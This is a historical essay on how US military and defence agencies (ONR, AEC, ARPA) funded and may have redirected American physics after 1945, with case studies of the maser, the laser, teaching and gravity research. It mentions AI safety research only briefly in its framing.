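# How military funding shaped scientific research after 1945, and what it predicts for AI safety research

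## How did the military become the main funder of American university science?

Military patronage of science means armed services or defence agencies paying for research, including research by civilians in universities. In the United States there was little of it before 1940. After the Second World War the armed services became the largest funders of American university science, and historians still disagree about how their money affected the research agenda, meaning which questions a field works on and how it divides people and money among them. Some argue that the services mostly paid for more of what scientists already wanted to do. Others, following the historian Paul Forman, argue that military money both enlarged physics and turned it towards different questions. A similar question now arises about AI safety research (work on preventing harm from AI systems, including misuse, failures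 and systems acting against human intentions), because defence, intelligence and other national-security bodies pay for part of it.

Senior American scientists wanted a civilian foundation to fund research after the war, but Congress took five years to create one. By then, a new office in the Navy Department was paying for research on campuses all over the country.

### The wartime contract

Before World War II, American universities relied mainly on private money for research. They spent little more than $20 million on it in 1930, and the Depression then reduced gifts from companies and philanthropists, according to Raymond Hagen's history in the Office of Naval Research's *Naval Research Reviews* (1986). In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, an electrical engineer and former vice president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), persuaded President Roosevelt to set up a civilian committee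 for weapons research. A year later Roosevelt placed it under a larger body, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Bush led. Federal spending on research and development rose from about $81 million in 1940 to over $706 million in 1944. OSRD itself had spent nearly half a billion dollars by the end of the war, according to an entry in Rothenberg (2001), *The History of Science in the United States*. The money bought radar sets, proximity fuses and large quantities of penicillin, among other things.

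Most OSRD scientists stayed at their universities and firms. OSRD signed contracts with these employers, which kept paying the researchers, and it reimbursed the costs, including overhead. A typical contract called for studies and a report on a stated problem, since nobody could promise a working device in advance. The contracts gave the government access to civilian researchers without enlisting them, and gave universities a new kind of income.

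Wartime research was regimented, and nearly all of it was classified and urgent. Hagen describes scientists at the end of the war as eager to return to their own laboratories and get away from military controls. Captain Robert Conrad, who had helped to run the Navy's side of the wartime programme, told an industrial audience in 1947 that the war had used up the pre-war stock of knowledge and added little to it. He thought the supply of new ideas had nearly dried up towards the end. Officers who shared his view believed that the Navy's next generation of weapons depended on research that wasn't aimed at any particular weapon.

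### Bush's foundation and the five-year delay

In November 1944 Roosevelt asked Bush how the country could apply the lessons of OSRD in peacetime. He wanted to know how to release wartime knowledge, continue medical research, aid research in public and private organisations, and find young scientific talent. Bush delivered his answer, *Science, the Endless Frontier*, to President Truman in July 1945. He proposed a National Research Foundation that would pay for scholarships and basic research (work aimed at general knowledge rather than a named application). The President would appoint the foundation's part-time members, who would choose its director. It would also have a national defence division, so that civilians would oversee long-range military research too. Bush estimated that the foundation would cost $33.5 million in its first year and $122.5 million by its fifth.

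Almost everyone in Washington favoured some foundation, but they disagreed over who should control it. Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia, who had been drafting science bills since 1942, wanted a director answerable to the President, money spread more widely across the country, public rights in patents from publicly funded work, and a place for the social sciences. Bush and his allies wanted scientists in charge and money for the best researchers wherever they were. A compromise bill passed the Senate in 1946 but died in the House. Congress passed a version closer to Bush's in 1947, and Truman vetoed it, objecting that it would hand public money to a part-time board of private citizens with a director he could not appoint. He signed the law creating the National Science Foundation (NSF) only in May 1950, after Congress had agreed to let the President appoint the director. The NSF's first-year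 budget was $225,000, less than a hundredth of what Bush had proposed.

A second attempt at civilian direction had failed even sooner. In November 1944 the Secretaries of War and the Navy asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up a Research Board for National Security to plan military research after OSRD closed. MIT's president, Karl Compton, agreed to chair it. Several research bills were already before Congress, and the Bureau of the Budget declined to transfer any funds to the board, which soon disappeared. Bush meanwhile wanted to close OSRD quickly, and he told Truman in August 1945 that this would be wise even if it left a serious gap in government-supported research.

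### The Navy steps in

The idea for a naval research office came from a few young reserve officers in the office that coordinated the Navy's wartime research. Their first chief, who called them his "Bird Dogs", had sent them round the Navy's laboratories to find out what each could do. They also sat in on OSRD meetings as recording secretaries, which gave junior officers an unusual view of how the country's science was run. From December 1942 two of them, Ralph Krause and Bruce Old, met in the evenings in Old's living room with George Karelitz, a Columbia professor then working for the Navy, to sketch a post-war organisation. The minutes of their first meeting open with the question of why a navy needs research. They answered that the Navy must counter foreign military science and stay ahead of it, and that industry would not find the work profitable enough to do in peacetime.

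The Bird Dogs had trouble selling their plan for a central research office. The Navy's bureaus, which bought its ships and guns, feared that such an office would veto their own research. When the proposal, signed by an admiral, reached Navy Secretary James Forrestal in October 1944, he instead set up an Office of Patents and Inventions under Rear Admiral Harold Bowen. In May 1945 he replaced it with a broader Office of Research and Inventions, also under Bowen. That office rested on wartime authority, and officials doubted that a body created under the war powers acts could commit public funds in peacetime (Babb, 2016, *Commemorating 70 Years of the Office of Naval Research*). The staff drafted a bill, which Congressman Carl Vinson, a longtime supporter of the Navy, steered through Congress while his colleagues were still debating Bush's proposed foundation. Truman signed it on 1 August 1946,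 creating the Office of Naval Research (ONR).

Forrestal had $40 million in unspent weapons-development funds, which the Navy moved into the account of the Office of Naval Research (ONR). Conrad had been touring campuses since late 1945, telling administrators, lawyers and professors that the Navy would pay for research on easier terms than they had known in the war. In an October 1946 speech, reprinted in ONR's *Naval Research Reviews* (1996), he counted more than 400 projects worth about $22 million, with over three-quarters of the total going to universities and colleges. Well over half of the projects cost less than $25,000 each, so together these small projects could have taken only about a quarter of the money, and a minority of large ones took the rest.

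Harvey Sapolsky's *Science and the Navy* (1990) calls ONR a "surrogate national science foundation" from 1946 to 1950. He argues that it took on this role largely through a bureaucratic accident, rather than through any special enlightenment in the Navy. The ambitions of ONR's first chief, Bowen, support this argument. He wanted the office to develop nuclear propulsion for ships but lost that task to the Bureau of Ships, according to Zuoyue Wang's entry on ONR in Rothenberg's encyclopedia. ONR then had a legal charter, a budget and no large engineering project, when universities needed money and no civilian foundation existed. The Bird Dogs' plan for working with university scientists became its main business more or less by default.

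Hagen's documents suggest that "accident" is only partly right. The reserve officers had campaigned for a central research office for nearly four years, and a memorandum of May 1945 from their admiral already listed financing basic research among the office's duties. Hagen was writing an anniversary history for the agency itself and relied on the papers and memories of men who claimed to have founded it, so his version probably gives them too much credit. Still, the dated memoranda are hard to dismiss. The two accounts are compatible if the accident was the programme's breadth. Some naval officers set out to build a research office for the Navy, but hardly anyone intended the Navy to become the general patron of American science. Wang adds that in the late 1940s, as the Navy's research budget shrank, other naval officers questioned whether the service should pay for academic research at all.

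Other federal agencies also funded university research before NSF existed. The Public Health Service was giving medical researchers grants by 1946, and the Atomic Energy Commission was paying for nuclear science on campuses soon afterwards, so Babb cannot be right that ONR was the only agency with the power to contract for university research in that period. ONR was unusual because it covered every major field of science. Wang repeats a joke of the time that its initials stood for "Office of National Research".

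### How an ONR contract worked

Researchers usually initiated the projects. Conrad offered universities support for investigations that scientists chose themselves, and said in his 1946 speech that government aid "must not degenerate into domination". His reason was practical. He defined research as the search for new knowledge of nature, and argued that nobody can map its path beforehand and that outside direction defeats its purpose.

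The university, as the legal contractor, then signed a general agreement with the Navy. In the eleven-page blank form that Hagen found, the contractor promised to supply people, facilities and materials and to use its "best efforts" on the work in Project Order One. This was a weak obligation by the standards of military purchasing, because a team that tried and found nothing had still fulfilled its contract. The two sides could add further project orders whenever they agreed on them, so one contract could cover a growing list of investigations on a campus without renegotiating the terms.

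Staff at the Office of Naval Research (ONR) chose which projects to support. In a 1956 account, the agency said it had judged projects from the start by the Navy's needs, scientific merit and budget. A naval officer headed ONR, but civilian scientists ran most of the programme. The role of programme officer, the official who chooses projects and deals with the researchers, took shape at ONR. Early choices relied heavily on personal acquaintance. Emanuel Piore, one of the first staff members, recalled that the system worked because everyone knew one another from the war and could settle a matter by calling a friend. This allowed quick decisions based on trust, but it must also have favoured the universities and fields that had done well out of wartime research. The founding law provided for a committee of up to fifteen eminent civilians, but they could only advise.

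The U.S. Congress's *An Act To establish an Office of Naval Research* (1946) also made the money unusually convenient. It let the Navy place research contracts without the advertising for bids that ordinary purchases required, waive performance bonds and pay in advance. Money that ONR committed in one year stayed available for four more, so a professor could plan an experiment, or take on a doctoral student, beyond the next annual appropriation. According to the Office of Naval Research's *Records Overview for Researchers*, ONR used only contracts until 1959, when it added grants.

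In return, the contractor had to send the Navy progress reports in triplicate, fully disclosing the work and its results, though the Navy could not require them more than once a month. Navy representatives could also inspect the work at any reasonable time. These requirements did not in themselves stop scientists from sharing their work with others. A 1950 article, *Research in human relations and training*, describes ONR contracts as leaving the scientist free to "initiate, explore, teach, and publish". This freedom was probably the most attractive term for scientists who had worked under classification rules during the war.

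The Navy did not state its larger expectations in the form, but ONR described them fairly openly in its 1956 account. The agency wanted early knowledge of findings that might help the fleet, and a body of specialists who knew naval problems and were available when needed. Its analysts surveyed the whole programme for gaps and tried to steer money towards areas likely to yield usable results, though they admitted that basic research made such planning difficult. ONR reported with satisfaction that geographers were "thinking increasingly in terms of research that will benefit the Navy". The aim is clear, but the size of the effect is open to doubt because ONR was taking credit for its own influence.

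A physicist might hold money from the Office of Naval Research (ONR) for years without a single instruction from an officer, but ONR could still influence the direction of research by bringing more people into his speciality than would otherwise have entered it. Wang reports that historians disagree about this arrangement. Critics hold that ONR's generosity made scientists feel freer of military control than they were. Others reply that practical problems can be healthy for a discipline, and that many scientists wanted to contribute to national defence.

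### Korea, Sputnik and four funders

The Korean War began in June 1950, weeks after Truman signed the NSF law, and weakened the case for handing basic research over to civilians. Defence budgets rose steeply while NSF started with almost no money. The services used some of their new money to expand applied work at universities. MIT, for example, opened the Lincoln Laboratory for air-defence research in 1951.

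In November 1950 the *Washington Post* welcomed the National Science Foundation (NSF) in an editorial that suggested the military had neglected basic science. Rear Admiral T. A. Solberg, the Chief of Naval Research, replied that the Office of Naval Research ran more than 1,200 contract programmes in over 200 university and industrial laboratories. He said about 90 percent of them were basic research with no requirement to produce applications (Gray, 1951, *Basic research in the Office of Naval Research*). That percentage depends on what the Navy chose to label as basic research. The Pentagon and NSF never defined the term in the same way, and a defence agency could apply it to work it had chosen with a military use in mind.

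Wang finds that the Korean War, and later the alarm over Sputnik, helped ONR deflect officers within the Navy who thought academic science a luxury, but that the agency grew more cautious in justifying it. From 1954 ONR also had to coordinate the development programmes of the Navy's bureaus and combine their budget requests with its own. Sapolsky describes how, over a longer period, bureaucratic struggles gradually eroded ONR's autonomy.

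The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. In February 1958 the Secretary of Defense, Neil McElroy, founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to take on urgent projects that the rival services were duplicating or neglecting. ARPA worked first on space and missile defence, and soon also on detecting nuclear tests. When a new civilian agency, NASA, took over much of the space work, ARPA turned to other fields, including materials science and, from 1962, computing. It had a small staff and no laboratories, and it often placed its contracts through the services, including ONR. Its officials could put a large sum into a few places at once, whereas ONR had typically spread modest sums over many.

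By the end of the 1950s an American physical scientist looking for federal money had four main places to go:

| Agency | Created | Head answered to | University research it supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONR | 1946 | Secretary of the Navy | Many projects in nearly every science, with ships, balloons and early computers |
| Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) | 1946 | Civilian commissioners | Nuclear physics, large accelerators, radiation biology and medicine |
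| NSF | 1950 | President | Basic research on scientists' own proposals, and graduate fellowships |
| ARPA | 1958 | Secretary of Defense | Large programmes in a few areas that the Pentagon had picked |

The Army and the Air Force also had research offices, and a laboratory could draw on several military sources at once. Charles Townes built the first maser, the microwave forerunner of the laser, at Columbia University in the early 1950s with money from ONR, the Army and the Air Force.

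The historian Thomas Haigh puts the military share of federal research money in the 1950s at about 80 percent. Federal accounts often combine research with weapons development, which costs far more and happens mostly in industry, so the military's share of university research funding could be quite different. Such estimates also depend on how they classify the Atomic Energy Commission, which was legally a civilian agency but built the country's nuclear weapons. Counting it as civilian lowers the military share and understates how much science served defence, while counting it as military includes research on cancer and cosmic rays.

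### Five routes from money to agenda

A funder can change what a field studies without giving orders. This can happen in at least five ways, which require different kinds of evidence to demonstrate.

Funders shape research most directly by choosing among proposals. Researchers submit more ideas than a funder can support, so the funder's criteria decide which go ahead. Under ONR's three tests, for example, if two projects had equal merit, the one closer to the Navy's needs had the better chance. Applicants also learn what gets funded and adjust their ideas before submitting them, an effect that a comparison of accepted and rejected proposals would miss.

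A funder can also enlarge one field relative to others. If it pays for more posts, assistants and equipment in one field, the balance between fields can shift even if every scientist freely chooses what to work on. According to another entry in Rothenberg's encyclopedia, physical studies gained precedence over biological ones in wartime oceanography and kept it afterwards. Counts of people, papers and money by field can reveal such a shift, but it is harder to estimate how the field would have grown with funding from other sources.

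Military funding also shapes research by training students, though this works more slowly. Research contracts pay for assistants, who learn the problems and techniques of the project that employs them and often use them throughout their careers. The Navy saw the value of this early. The May 1945 memorandum that proposed a naval research bureau also called for a corps of scientists within the Navy and a scientific reserve outside it. The effect of this training can outlast the funding by decades, and should be visible in dissertation topics and later careers.

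Whoever pays for an expensive instrument has some control over which measurements become possible and who gets to make them, but the same instrument may serve many purposes. ONR's first physics programme, in low-temperature research, made liquid helium cheap and easy for laboratories in general to obtain. By the agency's own account, the programme also helped lay the foundation for later work on the hydrogen bomb. ONR supported research on light nuclei at the California Institute of Technology for 25 years, including a large accelerator, and this work led to a better understanding of how the sun produces its energy. A funder can therefore steer research by controlling instruments, but finding out whether it did so requires examining the record of each instrument.

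Finally, secrecy changes a research agenda by limiting who can work on a question. Security clearance restricts who may join a project, and classification keeps results out of journals, so outsiders cannot check them or build on them. ONR's university contracts were attractive partly because they mostly avoided this. But the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made a broad class of nuclear information secret until the AEC chose to release it. Of the five routes, secrecy is the hardest to measure because counts of published papers leave out classified work.

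## Did military money change what physicists studied?

Historians debating the effects of military money have focused mostly on physics, because physicists received so much of it. Paul Forman, a historian at the Smithsonian Institution, started the debate in 1987 with his article "Behind Quantum Electronics", which argued that military money redirected physics. This claim is called the distortion thesis. Quantum electronics covers devices that make atoms or molecules release energy in step with a passing wave. The best known are the maser, which amplifies microwaves, and the laser, which does the same with light.

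### Forman's argument

Forman began by tracking membership of the American Physical Society, papers at its meetings, journal articles and budgets, and found exponential growth during and especially after the war. In a lecture on the period, David Kaiser (2020), a historian of physics at MIT, notes that American spending on basic research in physics grew 25-fold in about fifteen years, starting just before the war.

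Forman also reports that defence-related agencies supplied 96 percent of the funds for basic physics research at universities in 1949. By 1954 their share was 98 percent, even though Congress had created the NSF in the meantime to fund this kind of work.

Third, Forman thought that military patrons had drawn physicists towards techniques and instruments, and away from the understanding of nature that the physicists claimed to pursue. Quantum electronics drew on deep theory, but its researchers spent much of their effort building and improving devices, which the armed services wanted for radar, communications and timekeeping.

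Forman argued that physicists had lost control of their discipline, even though they proposed their own projects and felt free. In a passage that Kaiser quotes, he wrote that physicists pretended to "a fundamental character to their work that it scarcely had", while their patrons valued the work only as a tool.

This last charge is hard to test, because physicists would describe their work in much the same way whether they were free or only felt free. But they did know whom they were working for. Phelps and Pollard (1956), in *Physics, physicists, and security*, told fellow physicists that a large part of American physical research over the previous fifteen years, and a high proportion of physicists' working hours, had been related to national security in some way. Any illusion physicists had can only have been about how much this affected their choice of problems.

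### Whose money counts as military?

Kaiser says in the lecture that the figures of 96 and 98 percent include money from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). But the slides for the lecture, *Cold War Classroom* (Kaiser 2020), label the whole sum "from military", which overstates what the armed services paid. Kaiser doesn't give the AEC's part separately, so the services' own share could be a good deal lower.

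The AEC also paid for nearly all of the largest particle accelerators, such as the Bevatron at Berkeley. Physicists used these machines to find new particles so quickly that by 1952 they joked about discovering one every month. Hardly any of these particles had a foreseeable military use. If the AEC counts as a defence agency, defence money supported one of the least applied branches of physics as well as the devices Forman wrote about.

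Still, the AEC had its own reasons for building accelerators. It seems to have wanted a reserve of nuclear physicists, and accelerators were a way of getting and keeping them. In 1948 its scientific advisers said that physics needed only one machine of a new, more powerful type. The AEC built two, to avoid hurting physicists' "morale". A memo of July 1951 proposed one accelerator for every five nuclear physicists who were eager to use one, on the assumption that five physicists made an effective team. This came to about two a year for as long as "the international situation remains roughly as at present". In 1953 three-quarters of the physicists who finished doctorates with AEC support took jobs with the AEC.

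The two percentages show how dependent physics had become on military money. If they cover the same money as the 25-fold growth, then by 1954 everyone outside the defence agencies was paying for only about half as much physics as the whole country had paid for before the war (2 percent of 25 is 0.5). Other funders might have given more if the military had given less, but they would have needed to give far more to make up the difference. The percentages can't show whether the research changed, because an agency that paid for all of physics but accepted every proposal would have no influence over which questions physicists studied.

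### Kevles's reply

In 1990 the historian Daniel Kevles replied that physics has no natural course for anyone to divert. On this view, patrons (mostly foundations, wealthy individuals and universities) also shaped the physics of the 1930s, so it makes no sense to treat the physics of the 1950s as a departure from a true path.

Kevles accepted much of Forman's description. In the abstract of a working-paper version of *Cold war and hot physics*, he calls defence-related agencies the principal patrons of American civilian science between 1945 and 1957, and says that physics became part of the national-security research network "across a broad front". But he also says that physics flourished and diversified under these patrons, citing high-energy particle physics as well as quantum electronics and micro-electronics.

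Kevles makes a good case against the word "distortion", which implies that physics has a proper course. His argument is weaker against the rest of Forman's thesis. The claim that military money changed physics requires only a comparison with what the same physicists would have studied under a different funder, and neither course has to be the proper one. The change need not be bad, either. *Science policy and the Cold War* (2017) points out that most people approve of what university scientists did for the Allies in the Second World War, so serving national security is not in itself improper. The essay treats how best to guide research as a separate question.

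Part of the disagreement comes from conflating two claims. The first is that military money made physics larger than it would otherwise have been. The second is that it changed how physicists divided their efforts among questions. A patron could double every branch of physics without changing the balance between them, or keep the field the same size and move everyone into microwave research.

Historians can test the claim about volume by comparing the number of people and the amount of money in physics with those in other fields and other countries. The claim about direction is harder to test. The best evidence would be the size of each speciality before and after the money arrived, the proposals that agencies turned down, and the plans physicists made before anyone offered to fund them. It would also help to know what physicists did when a military patron withdrew, as happened to some projects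 in 1970.

### The growth of physics

There is strong evidence that military money increased the amount of physics being done. Every academic field in the United States grew quickly after the war, partly because the GI Bill paid for veterans to study, but the number of physics doctorates grew about twice as fast as the number in all other fields combined. Population doesn't explain this, because Kaiser found that the share of Americans aged 25 to 29, the usual age for doctoral study, was falling while physics boomed and rising when it later collapsed.

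Officials wanted this growth. In 1950 Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist and member of the AEC, described scientific manpower as a "war commodity" that the country should stockpile and ration. Later in the decade, politicians and officials repeated a claim that the Soviet Union was training two to three times as many engineers and applied scientists each year as the United States. The figure came from Nicholas DeWitt, a Harvard researcher whose work the CIA secretly helped fund, and he had attached warnings to it about part-time students and uneven standards. His category also included agriculture and health. Kaiser calculates that leaving these out and adding science and mathematics shrinks the Soviet lead by a factor of ten.

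After Sputnik, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act of 1958, worth about $1 billion, which paid for some 7,000 graduate fellowships in its first four years. Congress limited the aid to fields it considered useful for defence, including science, mathematics and engineering. This was education money rather than research money from the armed services, so part of the growth of physics came from general fear of the Soviet Union and would not appear in a count of military contracts. Canada and Britain had similar enrolment patterns. Pentagon and AEC contracts were therefore probably a large cause of the boom, but not the only one.

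### What Harvard's physicists wanted in 1944

Testing the claim about direction requires a record of what physicists planned to do before the Navy offered to pay. *Physics Between War and Peace* (Galison, 1988) describes one from Harvard. In November 1944 the university set up a panel to plan the expansion of its physical sciences, and the physicist Edwin Kemble wrote the case for his department. He called nuclear physics "the field of greatest interest" and listed solid-state physics alongside it. Harvard had built much of its reputation on spectroscopy, which works out the structure of atoms and molecules from the light they absorb and emit. Kemble thought physicists had largely solved the problems in that field and that further work would bring diminishing returns.

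These plans are evidence against the simple claim that the services chose which fields grew. Kemble picked nuclear and solid-state physics nearly two years before ONR existed, and he gave scientific reasons. But he was writing during the war, and he also cited national defence, the usefulness of physicists in emergencies and the possibility of atomic energy. He wanted Harvard to spend $30,000 a year running a cyclotron and $100,000 on a new electronics building. The war had already changed what an ambitious department wanted, so it is difficult to find a plan from these years that military needs had not influenced.

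Galison focuses mainly on how physicists worked. He argues that between 1943 and 1948 important parts of the profession came to accept large teams, central planning and close work with engineers, because radar and the atomic bomb had made this style look successful. A physicist who had learned to work this way would favour questions that suited a large team and an expensive machine, regardless of who funded the work.

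### The maser

The maser came out of the study of molecular spectra, roughly the area that Kemble thought was becoming exhausted. But radar had given physicists good microwave sources and detectors, which let them measure molecules far more precisely. Charles Townes, who had worked on radar at Bell Telephone Laboratories during the war, took up this microwave spectroscopy and continued it at Columbia University.

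The three services funded Townes through Columbia's Radiation Laboratory. They wanted sources of shorter waves than radar then used, and in 1950 ONR asked him to lead a committee on how to generate them. They did not ask him for a maser, because nobody had thought of one. In his memoir *How the Laser Happened* (1999), Townes says the idea came to him in April 1951, on a park bench in Washington, on the morning of a committee meeting.

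Albert Einstein had described the underlying physics in 1917, as Invention & Technology's *Amazing Light* recounts. A molecule that holds extra energy can release it when a wave of the right frequency passes, and the energy joins the wave in step with it. In Townes's device, a beam of such molecules entered a metal cavity, where each release strengthened the wave and so set off more releases. Townes and his student James Gordon, with help from Herbert Zeiger, got it working in the spring of 1954. It ran at a wavelength of 1.25 centimetres, which radar engineers had already reached. The services had hoped for shorter waves but got an extremely steady source instead.

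Without this money, Townes would probably still have studied molecules with microwaves. He had the skills, and Columbia already had a tradition in the field. In *Physics folding* (1981), Emanuel Piore, a former chief scientist of ONR, recalls that Isidor Rabi's group there was using radio waves to measure beams of molecules extremely precisely in the 1930s, when federal money for research was negligible. It is less clear that Townes would have spent three years on a maser. He remembered Rabi and another senior colleague, Polykarp Kusch, telling him after about two years that it wouldn't work and that he was wasting money. The armed services' general support for the laboratory let him carry on. Here military money may have protected an unusual idea from the judgement of other physicists, though this account comes from Townes himself, who turned out to be right.

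The maser would very likely have been invented without American military funding, since Nikolai Basov and Aleksandr Prokhorov arrived at the same principle independently in Moscow. But the Soviet Union was also spending heavily on military science, so we can't infer from their work what physicists would have done if there had been less interest in radar.

### The laser

According to Joan Lisa Bromberg's *The Birth of the Laser* (1988), a staff member of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research suggested to Townes and other senior physicists early in 1957 that they extend the maser to much shorter waves, even into the infrared. Most people in the field then believed that masers would become harder to build as the wavelength shrank. At the end of the summer Townes worked through the equations and found that visible light would probably be easier than infrared, because it needed no more excited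 atoms and physicists already had good techniques for handling it.

Townes was also a consultant to Bell Laboratories, where his brother-in-law Arthur Schawlow had been thinking about the same problem. They worked out the theory together, AT&T applied for a patent, and in August 1958 they submitted the paper that brought other groups into the field. Meanwhile, Townes asked the Air Force office for money to build a potassium-vapour laser as a tool for spectroscopy and measuring lengths, and the office quickly funded it. The Air Force had suggested the general direction before Townes took it up, but Bell was already involved in the theory when he applied for the grant. If the Air Force had refused, he could plausibly have continued through Bell.

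ARPA became involved through Gordon Gould, a Columbia graduate student who had sketched his own design for a laser in November 1957. He left without a degree and joined a small defence contractor called TRG. His notes listed uses in measurement, chemistry, radar and communication, but he was most excited by the energy that a focused beam could deliver to a tiny spot. TRG asked ARPA for $300,000. ARPA was interested in beam weapons, among other things, and had more money than it could easily spend, so it awarded $999,000 for a secret programme. Despite the secrecy, Gould presented some unclassified calculations at a conference in June 1959.

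Neither project had produced a working laser by the end of 1960. Bromberg's account makes it possible to compare the main groups by who paid for them:

| Group | Who paid | Working lasers by the end of 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia University (Townes) | Air Force | None |
| TRG (Gould) | ARPA | None |
| Hughes Research Laboratories (Maiman) | Hughes | Ruby, the first laser |
| IBM (Sorokin and Stevenson) | IBM | Two, using crystals with added uranium or samarium |
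| Bell Laboratories (Schawlow and Devlin) | Bell | Dark ruby |
| Bell Laboratories (Javan, Bennett and Herriott) | Bell | Helium and neon gas, the first continuous laser |

Companies paid for most of the devices that worked, but the services had already paid for much of the training and many of the meetings that the company groups depended on. Theodore Maiman had just designed a lightweight ruby maser for the Army's Signal Corps, and his first laser used a ruby left over from maser experiments. He learned about his rivals' difficulties at a conference in September 1959 that Townes had organised at ONR's request. The two IBM physicists came home from the same conference and dropped their other work. Ali Javan had spent his doctorate and four further years in Townes's group at Columbia. IBM's head of research, Piore, had come from ONR.

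Bromberg concludes that by the late 1950s academic, industrial and military scientists were too closely connected for anyone to separate their interests. The laser appealed to all of them. She also writes that the scientists who handed out money at ONR and the Air Force office "were not mere mouthpieces for the needs of the military", since many felt loyal to their disciplines. This weakens the claim that officers pulled physicists away from their own questions. But we would also expect it if Forman were right, because people who share a patron for fifteen years may come to find the same problems interesting.

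Military influence became more obvious once the laser existed. In 1962 the general in charge of the Army's missile work thought it might be "the biggest breakthrough in the weapons area since the atomic bomb", and soon nearly every service agency supported laser research or talked of doing so. Robert Seidel (1988), in *How the Military Responded to the Laser*, argues that rivalry between the services and a "cash and crash" approach moved the emphasis too early from research to development and scaling-up, with the services pressing for large devices before people understood small ones. The evidence that military money changed the direction of research is therefore better for the years after 1960 than for the invention of the laser itself.

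### After the laser

Quantum optics, which studies light as individual quanta, and nonlinear optics, which studies how light behaves differently inside materials when it is intense, both expanded with the laser. They are good places to look for distortion because the armed services were so interested in lasers. Bromberg returned to the question in a 2006 article in *Isis* and concluded that work on devices had not kept physicists in quantum optics from fundamental problems, some of which arose from the devices. Benjamin Wilson's *The Consultants* (2015), a study of nonlinear optics, examines physicists' second careers as advisers to companies and defence bodies. Consulting exposed them to military problems without any grant that a historian could count.

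A physicist could also use his techniques on other problems. Robert Dicke worked on radar at MIT during the war and then spent about ten years on what was in effect quantum optics, according to an essay adapted from the book *Cosmology's Century* and reposted by AMICOR (2020). In the late 1950s he decided to apply the new laboratory methods to gravity, which experimenters had neglected. Military research had trained him and improved his instruments, but it did not determine what he did with them. One career can't show how common this was, and most physicists may have stayed closer to the problems they were trained on.

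### Universities and classrooms

Stuart Leslie's *The Cold War and American Science* (1993) examines military funding at MIT and Stanford. Leslie argues that defence contracts built up whole laboratories there as well as supporting separate projects, and that military problems passed from the laboratories into courses, textbooks and graduates' careers. Stanford became a centre for microwave electronics, surrounded by companies that also sold to the military. His evidence goes further than Forman's because it shows how a sponsor's interests could become an ordinary part of engineering education. But MIT and Stanford were among the universities most involved in defence work, so the effect there may have been stronger than usual.

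Kaiser calls Forman's explanation one-dimensional, a kind of "dollar determinism", because it does not explain how a budget changes an idea. His own explanation is class size. Before the war, American teachers of quantum mechanics spent time on what the theory meant, including what its uncertainties implied about explanation in physics. In the 1930s, doctoral students at the California Institute of Technology recorded questions of this kind in a shared notebook about their oral examinations. In the early 1950s, some students complained that they had prepared for such questions but had not been asked any.

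Kaiser collected lecture notes from graduate courses in the mid-1950s and looked up each course's enrolment. Courses taught in a philosophical style averaged about 13 students, and nearly 13 percent of their notes dealt with interpretation, compared with about 39 students and less than 3 percent for courses taught in a practical style. He also examined 6,261 problems in 33 graduate textbooks from 1949 to 1978. About 10 percent of the problems required an answer in words in books published while enrolments were rising, compared with nearly half in books published soon after the boom collapsed. Stanford's department used true-or-false questions to examine doctoral students when it was at its largest, and returned to essays when numbers fell.

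He also tested other explanations. Several physicists with long service in wartime laboratories went back to teaching in the old style, so the war alone did not explain the shift toward calculation. A department's teaching style also did not match the kinds of jobs its students took. In western Europe, where enrolments put little pressure on teachers, textbooks kept their long philosophical sections, while books in Canada and Britain resembled the American ones.

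This is the best evidence of a change in the content of physics, because Kaiser compares similar courses at the same time and then follows textbooks through a boom and a bust. It is still a correlation, since large departments may have differed from small ones in other ways, and the tastes of students and teachers changed a good deal between 1955 and 1975. If he is right, the services and the AEC changed physics without anyone in them holding a view about quantum theory. They wanted more physicists, so classes grew, and teachers dropped the questions that were slow to mark. The same preference could also affect promotions. In the mid-1950s Berkeley refused to promote Roland Good, who worked on the foundations of quantum field theory, partly because his research did not produce suitable thesis topics for its many doctoral students.

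A patron can therefore change the mix of questions a field studies just by making the field grow too fast. Kaiser presents this as a correction to Forman, but it also supports part of Forman's thesis, because it explains how military money could change physics even if physicists weren't fooling themselves.

### Gravity

Gravitational physics is a useful comparison because private patrons supported it when the military mostly did not. *The Price of Gravity* (Kaiser and Rickles, 2018) describes how two rich and eccentric businessmen, Roger Babson and Agnew Bahnson, gave generously to the field between the late 1940s and the early 1960s, when it had few other institutional sources of support. It also describes how they helped bring the field's researchers together as a community.

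A letter from December 1955 suggests why they were needed. John Toll, head of physics at the University of Maryland, told the Princeton physicist John Wheeler that federal agencies paid for much of American physics through short contracts, mostly in fields with "more immediate applicability to defence problems". *The Chapel Hill Conference in Context* (Rickles, 2011) reproduces part of the letter, which is direct testimony that the contract system left out general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. The letter is stronger evidence about the direction of research than the laser, because Toll was explaining the gap while it still existed.

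But Toll's first reason was that relativity was extremely hard and progress might take many years. Physicists had their own doubts about it. Around this time Samuel Goudsmit, the editor of the leading American physics journal, proposed to stop publishing papers on relativity, and Wheeler had to intervene. The physicist André Mercier, quoted in Rickles's *Private Patronage and the Renaissance of General Relativity*, recalled that the subject had also drifted into mathematics departments. Military patrons may have prolonged the neglect of gravity, but they can't have been its only cause.

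The private patrons also had practical hopes, some less plausible than the Pentagon's. Babson wanted a material that would block gravity, which general relativity rules out. His foundation offered prizes for essays on gravity control, but serious physicists stayed away until Bryce DeWitt won $1,000 in 1953 with an essay attacking the idea. Hopes of controlling gravity also motivated the private funding for a 1957 conference at Chapel Hill, North Carolina, that helped revive the field (Rickles 2021, *Behind the scenes of the 1957 Chapel Hill Conference*). Bahnson, who had made his money in industrial air conditioning, paid for an institute there under DeWitt and his wife, the physicist Cécile DeWitt. He had planned from the start to put it at a university, and he followed Wheeler's suggestion to include a statement in its publicity denying any connection with anti-gravity research.

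The comparison is also no longer clean by 1957, because the Air Force had begun to pay for relativity research. Joshua Goldberg, the physicist who managed part of this support, gave the conference $5,000 and arranged free military flights, which eventually brought in physicists from eleven countries. Goldberg later repeated a story that an Air Force officer had hoped for an anti-gravity device, but he stressed that nobody could verify it. Whatever the motive, physicists used the money and the flights for ordinary research on relativity.

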